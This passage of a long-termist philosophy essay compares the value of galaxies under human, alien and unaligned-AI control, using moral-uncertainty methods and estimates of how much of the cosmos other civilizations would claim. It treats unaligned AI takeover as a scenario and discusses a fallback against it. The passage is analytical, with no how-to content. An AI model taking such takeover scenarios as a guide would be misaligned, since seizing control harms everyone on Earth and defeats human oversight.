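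Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, warns that an AI that killed all life on Earth might not end suffering, because it could create digital minds. He expects such an AI to have less empathy than humans, partly because it would never have had to care for children.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that, whether or not it would be good for humanity to colonize space, it would probably be worse if other agents did, largely because they expected our descendants to be more likely than other agents to share our considered preferences. In a 2021 critique, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that their optimism about a human future is much less secure for people who give extra weight to preventing suffering. His objection lowers the estimated value of a human future, but it doesn't by itself show that aliens would do better. Both sides could be right if a galaxy under human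 control would be bad and one under alien control would be worse.

Participants also considered how bad the bad galaxies would be. The one who guessed a ninth for AI control thought the worst experiences might be about five times as bad as the best are good. He saw no strong reason to expect an AI to produce them on purpose, and thought accidental suffering would be much milder per unit of computing. Another participant gave some weight to moral views that put suffering first, and his best guess was that control by an unaligned AI would have negative value.

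The invented example shows how much these positions differ. In it, a harmful galaxy is worth −0.2, which might describe a busy civilization with many unhappy workers. If harmful galaxies were instead full of the worst possible experiences, at −5, and the probability of harm stayed at 5% under either kind of control, foreign control would be worth 0.08 − 0.25 = −0.17. Own control would be worth 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, and r would be −1.7. Soares avoids this result by treating the worst futures as so unlikely that their probability rounds to zero.

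Aliens who care about minds are more likely to produce the best galaxies and also the worst, because, as Soares observed, they can create torment as well as joy. They could want their friends to be happy and their enemies to suffer, or think that wrongdoers deserve centuries of punishment. In a conflict with someone who loved children, they could threaten the children, which would be pointless against an opponent who cared only about paperclips. Soares notes that humans are themselves both sentient and capable of sadism.

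Suppose a galaxy controlled by an indifferent AI has a 1% chance of being excellent and a 1% chance of being harmful, while one controlled by aliens who care about minds has a 15% chance of being excellent and a 10% chance of being harmful. In all other cases, the galaxy is empty.

| Value of a harmful galaxy | Indifferent AI | Aliens who care about minds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| −2 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

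At the milder value, a galaxy controlled by the aliens is worth about sixteen times as much as one controlled by the AI. At the harsher value, both are worse than an empty galaxy, and the aliens' galaxy is the worse of the two.

Soares guesses that the overlap would do more good than harm, and that sadistic aliens are fairly rare. He admits that it's hard to be confident in either direction after seeing only one technological species. Humans care about minds too, so their galaxies could also be either wonderful or terrible. Some writers hope that humans are unusually compassionate, because they seem more compassionate than other animals on Earth. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because no other animal on Earth has been able to cause suffering on the scale of factory farming.

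## Uncertainty about which view is right

Hugo expects aliens to fill a galaxy with lives as good and as numerous as the ones humans would create there. He is sure of the facts but thinks each of two moral views is 50% likely to be correct. On the impartial view, the alien galaxy is worth as much as the human one, so r is 1. On a more extreme version of Carla's species loyalty, it is worth only a hundredth as much, so r is 0.01. Learning more about the aliens wouldn't remove Hugo's moral uncertainty.

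If Hugo averages the two figures and sets r at about 0.5, the result depends on a choice of scale that neither view determines.

### Weighting each view by its credence

The simplest policy is to follow whichever view seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result then depends on how finely a person divides up the views. Suppose Hugo is 60% confident in impartiality and 40% confident in loyalty, so he follows impartiality. If he then notices that impartiality has hedonist and objective-list versions, and gives each 30%, he would follow loyalty instead, even though he has learned nothing in its favour.

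He could instead choose whichever act is most likely to be right, but then he would be ignoring how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who isn't sure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, accepting that she will do something slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something extremely wrong.

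Their own rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given moral view, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across views, weighted by the person's credence in each, meaning how likely she thinks the view is to be correct. With two views, this is

(credence in A × choiceworthiness on A) + (credence in B × choiceworthiness on B)

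and the person should choose the option with the highest result.

The rule follows the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts. Someone who thinks a mushroom is 60% likely to be safe doesn't eat it, because dying is much worse than going without it. We use the same method for uncertain questions in mathematics as in biology, so MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to change it for moral questions.

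### Two answers from the same beliefs

To apply the rule, Hugo has to put both views on one scale. He could set human control at 1 on both, or set alien control at 1 on both:

| | Impartial view | Loyal view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human control set at 1* | | | |
| Human control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alien control | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| *Alien control set at 1* | | | |
| Human control | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
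| Alien control | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With human control set at 1, r is 0.505. With alien control set at 1, r is 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02. Hugo's credences are the same in both calculations, and so is the relative value of a human and an alien galaxy on each view.

The difference can change what he should do. Suppose he can either let the aliens have the galaxy or try to secure it for humans. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and failure would leave the galaxy empty. The attempt is therefore worth 0.2 times as much as human control, and he should make it only if r is below 0.2. On the first scale he should let the aliens have the galaxy, and on the second he should make the attempt.

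Many other scales are possible. If Hugo sets human control at 1 on both views and then multiplies all the loyal view's figures by k, he gets

r = (1 + 0.01k) ÷ (1 + k)

The first scale has a k of 1 and the second a k of 100. A k of 10 gives an r of 0.1, and r can take any value between 0.01 and 1 depending on the choice of k. Moving from the first scale to the second has the same effect on r as keeping the first and raising his credence in loyalty from 50% to 99%.

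The problem resembles the two-envelope puzzle, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one. The other holds either half or twice as much, which seems to average 1.25 times what you have, so you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) extends the puzzle to moral weights. In his example, a person can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. She gives equal credence to counting every animal equally and to counting animals by brain size. Counting by brain size makes an elephant worth a quarter of a human, on an outdated estimate that Tomasik keeps for simplicity. If helping the human has a value of 1, helping the two elephants is worth either 2 or ½, an average of 1.25, so she should help the elephants. But if helping the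 two elephants has a value of 1, helping the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should help the human.

Uncertainty about facts doesn't cause this problem. Suppose the person measured pleasure by one standard, knew that a human's pleasure came to 1, and thought the two elephants' came to either ½ or 2. The average of 1.25 would then be correct, because all the figures would be on the same scale. Similarly, if Hugo were a convinced impartialist who didn't know whether the aliens were as happy as humans or almost joyless, he could use the value of the human galaxy as a fixed unit, and r would be 0.505.

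Each moral view measures value on its own scale. Multiplying every figure on one scale by 1,000 doesn't change what someone certain of that view should do, but it can reverse what someone unsure between the two views should do. Tomasik concludes that anyone who averages moral weights across views has, knowingly or not, chosen a scale arbitrarily.

### Whether two views share a unit

MacAskill and colleagues think that some pairs of views have a natural common unit. Two utilitarians might agree about everything that affects humans and disagree only about whether animals count. It seems obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both views. If Hugo's loyal view were just the impartial view with a discount for foreign lives, human control would be the natural unit, and r would be 0.505.

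But loyalty could also be a bonus for humans. Carla adds 900 to the value of a human galaxy that would otherwise be worth 100. She would make the same choices if she left human galaxies at 100 and divided the value of alien ones by ten. MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A prioritarian might care more than a utilitarian about the badly off, or care less about the well off, and we don't seem able to tell which from her choices.

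Hugo could try to settle this by asking what loyalty is like. A father who loves his daughter can care as much about the girl next door as a stranger would, because his love for his daughter is something extra. If loyalty to humanity is like that, the alien galaxy keeps its value, the human one becomes a hundred times as valuable, and r is about 0.02. Someone who thinks alien lives hardly matter is applying a discount, so her view fits the figure of 0.505.

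People can also compare the strength of their convictions over time. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Laura once thought that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A woman who became loyal to humanity after years of impartiality might likewise be able to tell whether she had come to care more about humans or less about everyone else. Hugo has never fully held either view, so he has no such change to compare.

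Later writers on animal welfare have suggested basing the scale on experiences that people know first-hand. You know how your own stubbed toe feels, and you want the pain to stop whichever theory of suffering is true, but you don't know how another creature's pain compares. For a human judge, this favours setting human control at 1. But an alien with the same two views and the same credences as Hugo would set alien control at 1 and get 0.02, while Hugo gets 0.505. That would be strange if they were trying to answer the same question. Knowing how a stubbed toe feels also doesn't show whether loyalty is a bonus or a discount.

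Even a unit that seems natural can give one view nearly all the influence. In the example of the galaxy that could hold 10 billion lives at welfare 10 under human control or 200 billion at welfare 1 under foreign control, foreign control would raise total welfare by 100 billion and lower average welfare by 9. If a unit of total welfare counts the same as a unit of average welfare, as it would in a universe with one inhabitant, foreign control is the better choice unless the judge is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that no choice of unit solves the problem. With a different unit, the average view would dominate choices about small populations and the total view would dominate choices about large ones.

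### Equal influence for each view

When two views have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling them so that the values of the available options have the same variance (a measure of spread around the average) on each view. The person then maximizes expected choiceworthiness as before. The rescaling is meant to stop one view from dominating just because it uses bigger numbers.

Suppose Hugo has three options: alien control, the attempt with a 20% chance of success, and leaving the galaxy empty. If human control is worth 1, these options are worth 1, 0.2 and 0 on the impartial view, and 0.01, 0.2 and 0 on the loyal view. The loyal values are closer together, so he has to multiply them by about 4.7 to give both views the same variance. That gives an r of about 0.18, so he should slightly prefer the attempt.

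A simpler alternative to using the variance is to set each view's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, which in this case gives almost the same r. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that sort nearly everything into the permitted and the forbidden. They imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can be. Under the simpler rule, lying to a murderer at the door could count as being as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so she shouldn't do it even to save her family. Reducing Suffering adds that a person unsure whether only her own welfare matters, or that of all animals, would probably have to be selfish under this rule, because it is much easier to improve one life by a given fraction than to improve all of them by the same fraction.

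Equalizing the variance has a cost, because r then depends on which options happen to be available:

| How Hugo sets the scale | r | Is the attempt better than alien control? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control is 1 on both views | 0.505 | No |
| Alien control is 1 on both views | 0.02 | Yes |
| Equal variance, three options | 0.18 | Yes |
| Equal variance, with guaranteed human control as a fourth option | 0.48 | No |

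Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the decision. Suppose Hugo were 51% confident in the impartial view and could choose only between alien control and the attempt. With two options and equal variance, views that disagree always favour their preferred options by the same amount, whatever the stakes, so his slightly greater confidence in the impartial view would favour alien control. If he then learned that he could also leave the galaxy empty, he should switch to the attempt, even though an empty galaxy ranks last on both views.

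MacAskill and colleagues know that their method's result depends on which options are available. Calculating the variance over every conceivable option would avoid this, but no one could do that, so they tentatively use the available ones. They offer the method as a fair way to decide when there is no fact about how two views compare. Hugo's 0.18 therefore only helps him decide between these three options, and he shouldn't reuse it for the next galaxy.

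### A parliament of views

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that avoids a common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Even a large majority could then lose to a small minority, so it has a reason to look for a compromise. The person making the decision actually takes the option with the most votes, because a real lottery might select one that almost nobody supported.

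In Hugo's parliament, 50 delegates favour alien control and 50 favour the attempt. Without a deal, each option would have an even chance. That lottery is worth (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6 on the impartial scale and (0.01 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.105 on the loyal scale. Suppose a treaty could guarantee humans 15% of the galaxy and leave the rest to the aliens. The treaty is worth 1 to the impartial delegates, who don't mind who gets which part, and about 0.16 to the loyal ones. Both groups prefer it to the lottery, so they vote for it, and nobody has to compare a unit on the impartial scale with one on the loyal scale.

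Maximizing expected choiceworthiness could lead Hugo to reject this compromise. If he gives alien control a value of 1 on both views, the treaty scores about 8.4 and the attempt 10.1. He would then make the attempt, even though the treaty is five times as good on the impartial view and only a fifth worse on the loyal one. Newberry and Ord argue that the rule tends to favour extreme options in this way.

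A parliament also limits the influence of views with enormous stakes. Suppose Hugo gave 99% credence to impartiality and 1% to a fanatically loyal view on which a human galaxy is worth a billion alien ones. With the value of alien control set at 1 on both views, r would be about 0.0000001. The fanatical view would then decide almost everything, whereas in the parliament it would have one delegate in a hundred.

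The parliament gives Hugo a decision but no figure for r. It can also produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose a third of the delegates rank human control first, alien control second and AI control third. Another third rank alien control first, then AI, then human. The rest rank AI control first, then human, then alien. If the delegates vote on two options at a time and make no deals, two-thirds prefer human control to alien control, two-thirds prefer alien control to AI control, and two-thirds prefer AI control to human control.

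Hugo must also decide how many decisions to put to the delegates at once. If they vote on galaxies one at a time, the loyal delegates can't trade a galaxy they care little about for one they care about a great deal. Newberry and Ord admit that voting this way can lead to a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. Letting the delegates settle everything in a single session would solve the problem in theory, but nobody could work out what they would decide.

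### Dividing the galaxies

A person who is torn between several views and has many galaxies to allocate can give each view a share. Tomasik prefers this solution, in which factions in his head bargain and split his resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar policy for charity, where donors divide their donations in proportion to their credence in the views that recommend each cause. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

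Ines can allocate 1,000 empty galaxies. Humans would produce 100 units of flourishing in each galaxy, and aliens would produce 200. She gives equal credence to the impartial view and to a modest loyalty that requires one secure galaxy for humanity, as Ana's does, but is indifferent about the rest. The table shows the value of several allocations as a percentage of the best possible result on each view. It also includes a column for Carla, who gives human flourishing ten times as much weight as alien flourishing.

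| Human galaxies | Alien galaxies | Impartial view | Modest loyalty | Carla's loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 999 | 99.95% | 100% | 20% |
| 500 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the galaxies by credence would give each species 500. On the impartial view, that loses a quarter of the possible value, while the modest loyalist gains nothing from the last 499 human galaxies. Delegates who could bargain would agree on one human galaxy and 999 alien ones. The loyalist side would get everything it wanted, and the impartial side would give up 0.05% of the possible value.

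Bargaining achieves much less if Ines is torn between impartiality and Carla's view. Each galaxy that passes from aliens to humans is a loss on the impartial view and a gain on Carla's, so no division of these galaxies is better than another on both views. The delegates can only negotiate how many galaxies go to humans. They would have more to trade if the galaxies differed. For example, if aliens did no better than humans around certain kinds of star, the impartial delegates could let humans have the galaxies with those stars without losing anything they value.

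Even a modest loyalty to humanity can be hard to satisfy when the galaxies can't be shared. If whoever arrives first will take all 1,000, Ines can't set one aside for humans. A single galaxy is also little use to humanity if those who hold the neighbouring galaxies can seize it at any time.

The bargain also covers only what Ines controls, because it is between views she is weighing in her own mind. An unaligned AI that took all 1,000 galaxies would have no reason to honour it. The modest loyalist may be happy to let others have 99.9% of the universe when Ines divides it, but could still be left with nothing if an AI like this took over.

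Some views concern what happens everywhere in the universe. A person who gives special weight to preventing suffering wouldn't be satisfied with a painless tenth of the universe if there were torture in the rest. Her delegates might give up their whole share in return for a ban on torture everywhere. The impartial and loyal delegates would probably agree, since almost nothing they want requires torture.

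### Keeping control in order to reflect

People who don't know which view is right could keep control of the galaxies and think for longer. In 2018 Christiano argued that even if humans knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably use the universe well, they should strongly prefer to build an aligned one. An aligned AI would leave every option open, including handing control to something else later, whereas a handover might be irreversible. He saw no sign that people would reach satisfactory answers about what kind of life they want to exist before they had to decide what kind of AI to build.

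This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't need a common scale for weighing Hugo's two views against each other. Suppose that humans would eventually discover which view is correct and act on it, and that little would be lost by waiting. If the impartial view is correct and the aliens would do more good, humans can give them the galaxy later, and the only loss is from the delay. If the loyal view is correct, humans keep the galaxy and avoid a disastrous mistake. Waiting is therefore about as good as the best immediate choice by either view's standard.

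This argument assumes that the people in control would reflect well and then act on their conclusions. Suppose that, on the impartial view alone, alien control is worth 1, human control with good reflection is worth 2, and human control without it is worth 0.3. If q is the chance of good reflection, keeping control has an expected value of 2q + 0.3(1 − q), which is more than 1 only if q is above about 41%. If human control without good reflection were worth 0.9 instead, q would only need to be above about 9%. So the argument depends on both how likely humans are to reflect well and how well they would do if they didn't.

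There are reasons to doubt that humanity will reflect enough on which view is right, or do so impartially. It has done little moral reflection so far, and MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve only a small fraction of what it could. The people deciding whether to give up a galaxy would also be the ones who stood to lose it, so we wouldn't expect them to be impartial, however long they deliberated.

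Humans may lose the option to hand over a galaxy while they are still deciding whether they should. They could easily give away an empty galaxy, but if they settle it first, a trillion people may be living there by the time they conclude that aliens should have had it, and evicting those people would be wrong. Anyone who takes the argument for handing over seriously should therefore want humans to leave many places empty or settle them slowly. However, the longer humans wait, the fewer galaxies they can reach, because the universe is expanding.

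Aliens in control of a galaxy could also stop and think. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker can discover, and the aliens are more careful than we are, the same argument could favour leaving the galaxy with them. A person who judges by her own reflective values has more reason to want humans to do the thinking, because she expects their conclusions to be closer to hers.

Lowering r further because own control keeps options open would count the same advantage twice. Own control includes control by successors that humanity has chosen after reflection, so a good estimate of its value already allows for the possibility that people will change their minds and hand a galaxy over.

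### Counting niceness twice

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised a similar worry about generosity to aliens. Roughly, under this theory an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its position in the world. A strong civilization can then have a selfish reason to be generous, because before it knew whether it would be strong or weak, it would have wanted every civilization to follow a generous policy.

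When Christiano wrote that he found the golden rule compelling, Dai asked whether the rule was about what he valued or how he should act. If Christiano gave weight to aliens' welfare because of the rule, and also used a decision theory that recommends generosity, he might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice.

Suppose Jun thinks an alien galaxy is worth 0.2 of a human one before she considers the golden rule. The rule appeals to her, so she decides that she must care about aliens more than she had realised and raises the figure to 0.5. She then reasons that if humans give galaxies to aliens, civilizations elsewhere that think like us will give galaxies to beings like us. She values that benefit at 0.3 of a human galaxy for each one given away, which brings her total to 0.8. She would therefore rather give a galaxy to aliens than gamble on a 70% chance that humans control it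 and a 30% chance that it is empty.

But the golden rule may appeal to her only because generosity is a good policy. In that case she learned nothing new from it about what she values, so her first figure should have stayed at 0.2, the total should be 0.5, and she should take the gamble. Her r would be 0.2, because r measures the value of what happens in the alien galaxy, and gifts from civilizations elsewhere are a separate benefit of giving that galaxy away.

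Christiano partly accepted the point, since he thought the intuition would be weaker evidence about values if a decision theory explained it. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting. Dai also suggested distinguishing successors that would use our part of the universe well from those worth putting in charge because doing so leads to good control elsewhere. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the second benefit, though he thought the distinction was muddled.

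Jun could find out how much of her generosity is strategic by asking whether she would still want the aliens to flourish if no civilization anywhere would ever return the favour. Christiano wants to help people and farm animals who have little to offer him, which suggests that some of his concern would remain. This isn't conclusive, because a person who didn't yet know whether she would be helpless herself might also choose a policy of helping the helpless.

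The same mistake can make people too protective of human control. Someone reluctant to give a galaxy to aliens might take her reluctance as evidence of loyalty to her species and lower r. But she may have been reluctant only because the handover couldn't be undone. If she then also counts irreversibility as a reason to refuse, she counts the same concern twice. She could check by imagining that humans could take the galaxy back at any time. If she would then happily let the aliens have it, her reluctance was caution and is no reason to give alien lives less weight.

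## Consequences for choices about extinction, AI takeover and contact

If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, aliens might later settle the stars that humanity might have settled. If an unaligned AI killed everyone and then spread through space, it could take those stars first. The two disasters would be equally bad for the distant future if neither the aliens nor the AI would do anything good with the stars. Otherwise, which is worse depends on how many stars each would claim and how well each would use them.

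### What each disaster would lose

Let own control of all the resources humanity could reach have a value of 1. Three other numbers then determine what each disaster would lose:

- s is the share of those resources that aliens would claim if we vanished.
- a is the relative value of alien control.
- m is the relative value of control by an unaligned AI.

Both a and m are values of r, and people can estimate them as they would for a single galaxy. Extinction would leave aliens in control of a share s, so the loss would be 1 − sa. If an AI took everything, the loss would be 1 − m.

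Karl thinks that only human control has any value. Lena thinks that all civilizations, including those run by unaligned AIs, would do equally well. Mei thinks that aliens would do half as well as humans and an unaligned AI a quarter as well. If s is 0.84, they assess the disasters as follows:

| | a | m | Extinction loses | AI takeover loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lena | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
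| Mei | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

For Lena, extinction matters only because nobody would ever use 16% of the resources. Mei considers takeover worse than extinction because she thinks takeover would leave only 0.25 of the value, while extinction would leave 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. In general, takeover is worse than extinction if m is less than sa. If aliens would spread misery, extinction could lose more than 1. For example, it would lose 1.42 if a were −0.5.

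The formulas assume that the AI would claim as much as humanity could and keep everyone else out. An AI that killed everyone but never left Earth would cause about the same loss as extinction. The formulas also leave out the eight billion people alive now. Their deaths would be a further, terrible loss in an extinction or in an AI takeover that killed them.

### From Parfit's wars to space-faring civilizations

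In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the universe might not stay empty after human extinction. They list three possible replacements for humanity: a civilization descended from another animal on Earth, extraterrestrials, and an AI that humans had built and lost control of.

In 2022 Maxwell Tabarrok combined Singer's concern for other species with Parfit's concern for the distant future. Parfit thought that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing everyone would also prevent all later generations. Tabarrok argued that this would no longer hold if we found intelligent aliens nearby, since they would probably fill the galaxy whether or not we survived. Even finding microbes on a nearby planet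 would make intelligent aliens more likely.

One commenter replied that a small part of the future can still be far larger than the present. If human control would eventually produce a billion billion lives, 16% of them would be 160 million billion, far more than the eight billion people alive today. So Parfit could still be right about the two wars. Another commenter answered that people have to choose between preventing extinction and other causes, such as preventing enormous suffering in the future. If the loss from extinction is 0.16 instead of 1, preventing it is only about a sixth as valuable, which could change that choice.

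Tabarrok also thought that the existence of aliens should make people more willing to take risks. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of raising the value of human control from 1 to 1.1, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In an otherwise empty universe, its expected value is 0.99, which is less than 1, so we should reject it. On Lena's figures, extinction still leaves a value of 0.84, so the technology's expected value is 0.99 + 0.084, or about 1.07, and we should accept it.

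He gave biotechnology and AI as examples of technologies that would look better, but the argument is much weaker for AI. If the 10% risk is that a worthless AI takes over the universe, aliens get nothing, and the gamble is worth 0.99 again. A contributor to the online discussion *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* makes this point. If aliens would have used the resources as well as we would, an AI that shuts them out and makes something worthless does far more damage than a nuclear war that kills all humans. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post about good successors had already made much the same point.

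In a reply posted the same week, one reader pointed out that Tabarrok had assumed aliens would use resources as well as humans do. The reader thought this was a reasonable default, but suggested that models based on evolutionary biology and economic history might show whether our civilization is unusual. The reader doubted that either field was advanced enough for such models yet.

Another commenter argued that even a 20% chance that only humans care about everyone's welfare would be enough to favour human control, other things being equal. That seems right, but it wouldn't make *a* very low. If aliens had an 80% chance of doing as well as humans and would otherwise achieve nothing, *a* would be 0.8 and extinction would lose about 0.33.

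In 2025 an online series turned these arguments into two hypotheses, introduced in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis holds that, when making decisions, we should assume that s is high, meaning that if humanity never spreads through space, other civilizations will claim most of the resources it would have claimed. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis holds that humanity's civilization would use resources about as well as others would. If both are true, it matters little whether humanity founds a space-faring civilization, and much more whether any civilization it founds is a good one.

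A later post in the series multiplied an s of 0.84 by a cautious guess of 0.9 for similarity and concluded that about 75% of the value would survive human extinction.

However, the series compares aliens with whatever civilization humanity founds, including one run by an unaligned AI, so that quarter isn't a share of the value of own control. If such a civilization has a two-thirds chance of being under own control and would otherwise be worthless, its average value is 0.67. Aliens who did 90% as well as that average would have an a of 0.6, and extinction would lose 1 − (0.84 × 0.6), or about half the value of own control.

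### How the 84% estimate works

Since nobody has observed an alien civilization, estimates of s rely on models of how often civilizations appear and how fast they spread. *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* runs no new simulations and takes its figures from models by Finnveden (2019) and Tristan Cook (2022).

Cook's published graphs show how much of humanity's possible share would go unclaimed if humanity didn't exist. The post first estimates the average from the graphs by eye, at about 18%, and then gets 16% by measuring areas in pixels. Subtracting 16% from 100% gives the 84%. Finnveden's more conservative model implies that 36% would go unclaimed, so s is 0.64.

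These are averages over possible universes, some crowded and some nearly empty, and they depend heavily on how much weight each universe gets. The weights depend on decision theory. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choices cause, while under evidential decision theory they should consider everything their choices are evidence for. If the universe is infinite, it may contain exact copies of us who face the same choices. We can't affect them, but they will choose whatever we choose.

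An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two universes are equally likely:

- In the empty universe, you have no copies. Humanity could claim 1,000 galaxies, and nobody else would ever reach them.
- In the crowded universe, there are 100 exact copies of you, including yourself, on widely separated Earths. Each Earth's civilization could claim 200 galaxies, but others would claim 90% of these if it vanished.

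Under causal decision theory, you count only the galaxies your own civilization could claim, 1,000 in one universe and 200 in the crowded one. Others would claim 180 of these 1,200, so s is 0.15. Under evidential decision theory, you count the galaxies all your copies' civilizations could claim, which is still 1,000 in the first universe but 100 × 200 = 20,000 in the crowded one. Others would claim 18,000 of these 21,000, so s is about 0.86.

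The published estimates differ in the same way. The last column gives Mei's figure for the loss from extinction:

| Decision theory and model | s | Extinction loses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, Finnveden | probably below 0.01 | more than 0.99 |
| Causal, Cook | probably below 0.5 | more than 0.75 |
| Evidential with exact copies, Finnveden | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidential with exact copies, Cook | 0.84 | 0.58 |

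Mei thinks an AI takeover would lose 0.75. She should consider takeover worse than extinction if she uses either evidential figure, and extinction worse if she uses either causal figure. So her ranking of the disasters depends on a dispute about how to make decisions, even if she is certain of the values of a and m.

An s of 0.84 is therefore for making decisions, not for forecasting what will happen to the nearest galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Someone who agrees with him could still use a high s, because if Ord is wrong, their choice may be correlated with the choices of a great many copies of themselves.

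The argument also works only if the copies exist. The post's author accepts that there would be none if the universe were finite and some of its initial conditions could vary continuously. If we treat our choices as evidence about what less exact copies, or the founders of other space-faring civilizations, will do, s would probably be higher than 0.84. But a person's decision to fund pandemic prevention on Earth provides very little evidence about what an alien ruler will do.

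People who are unsure which decision theory is correct might average the results. The author suggests that the evidential figure would still dominate, because a choice affects far more if it goes together with the choices of many copies, but concedes that this argument isn't fully rigorous. Averaging raises the same problem as Hugo's fanatically loyal view, which could dominate his decision because its numbers were so large.

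Later life on Earth could raise s even on causal decision theory. Earth may remain habitable for another one or two billion years, which might be long enough for a new technological species to evolve. MacAskill has said that someone could reasonably assign a 90% chance to such a species evolving and a 90% chance to aliens settling the places we would have settled. If the two events were independent, the probability that nobody would replace us would be 1%.

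The chance that another intelligent species evolves after humans depends on how humans die out. A disease that killed only humans would leave other primates and octopuses alive, but a disaster that sterilized the planet would not. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay concluded that if life will only ever exist on Earth, risks to all life deserve much more attention than risks to humans alone. The difference is smaller if aliens will settle our region of space anyway.

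Some resources would also be lost while waiting for a replacement, because stars burn out. Cook's results suggest that aliens might arrive up to 40 billion years after humans would have, or even later. The 84% estimate comes with a guess that this delay would reduce it to about 79%. The guess assumes a 50% chance that the most important resources are dark energy, dark matter, or hydrogen and helium that aren't in stars, all of which would remain available longer than most starlight. The reduction could be larger if a civilization can use only stars. With an s of 0.79, Mei's loss from extinction rises from 0.58 to about 0.61.

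### Influence over what humans do

At the Existential Choices symposium, an online discussion held in 2025, one participant accepted that Civ-Saturation was plausible if there are other agents in the part of the universe we can affect. But he rejected Civ-Similarity, arguing that he had some control over what humans would do and could try to steer them towards the best futures, but had no control over aliens. He thought this mattered a great deal because the best futures were far better than middling ones.

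A defender of the hypothesis replied that it concerns the average value of a civilization, not the difference any one person can make. The participant said he had understood this. His point was that human civilization could develop in many ways, and that people alive now could influence which it takes.

Suppose humans and aliens would each achieve 10 units of value if nobody tried to improve the future. If human reformers are likely to raise the human figure to 15, a is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. The objection lowers a only by as much as reformers are likely to achieve, and a good forecast of own control already includes their work. Aliens may also have reformers, and if they succeed as well as ours and both groups want what the judge would want, a returns to 1. The objection is strongest for people who judge by their own reflective values, because they have less reason to expect alien reformers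 to agree with them.

The same participant asked whether releasing an unaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. This is a problem for anyone who sets a near 1 because we know so little about aliens. We also know little about what unaligned AIs would do, yet the later post in the series assumes that they would produce nothing of value. One possible reply is that people know something about how engineers train AIs. But some alien civilizations will also have lost control of their machines. Soares's wild guess is that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves this way. On that guess, if evolved aliens were worth 0.6, their runaway AIs were worth nothing, and each civilization claimed the same amount of space, the average a would be 0.4.

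### What surviving is worth

Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee own control, because the survivors might later lose control to an AI. If p is the chance that they keep it, and an AI takes over otherwise, preventing extinction gains

p + (1 − p)m − sa.

If p is 50%, Mei expects a gain of 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.42, or about 0.21. Replacing an otherwise certain AI takeover with human control would gain 0.75, more than three times as much. The main practical conclusion of the 2025 series is that people who accept both hypotheses should put less effort into preventing extinction and more into making sure that any civilization humanity founds is good.

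If p were below about 23%, the formula would give Mei a negative result, meaning the distant galaxies would on average be better off if humanity had died out first. This would be an absurd reason to let a pandemic spread, because the formula leaves out every person the pandemic would kill and its result depends on guesses that could easily be wrong. Even someone who trusted the guesses would do better to raise p.

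The series also discusses a fallback in case alignment fails. Engineers could give early AIs a preference against settling space, and remove it later if the AIs turned out to be aligned and still accepted correction. If an unaligned AI with this preference seized power, it would stay near Earth and leave the distant stars to aliens. Mei would value that outcome at 0.42 instead of 0.25.

The fallback could also make things worse. Lena thinks an unaligned AI would use the stars as well as anyone, so keeping it at home would lose 0.16. If Mei used Finnveden's causal figure, with an s below 0.01, she would expect almost nobody else to come. Keeping the AI at home would then lose nearly all of the 0.25 the AI would have achieved. The fallback also would not protect people on Earth, whatever its effect on distant stars.

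### Handing over to a good successor

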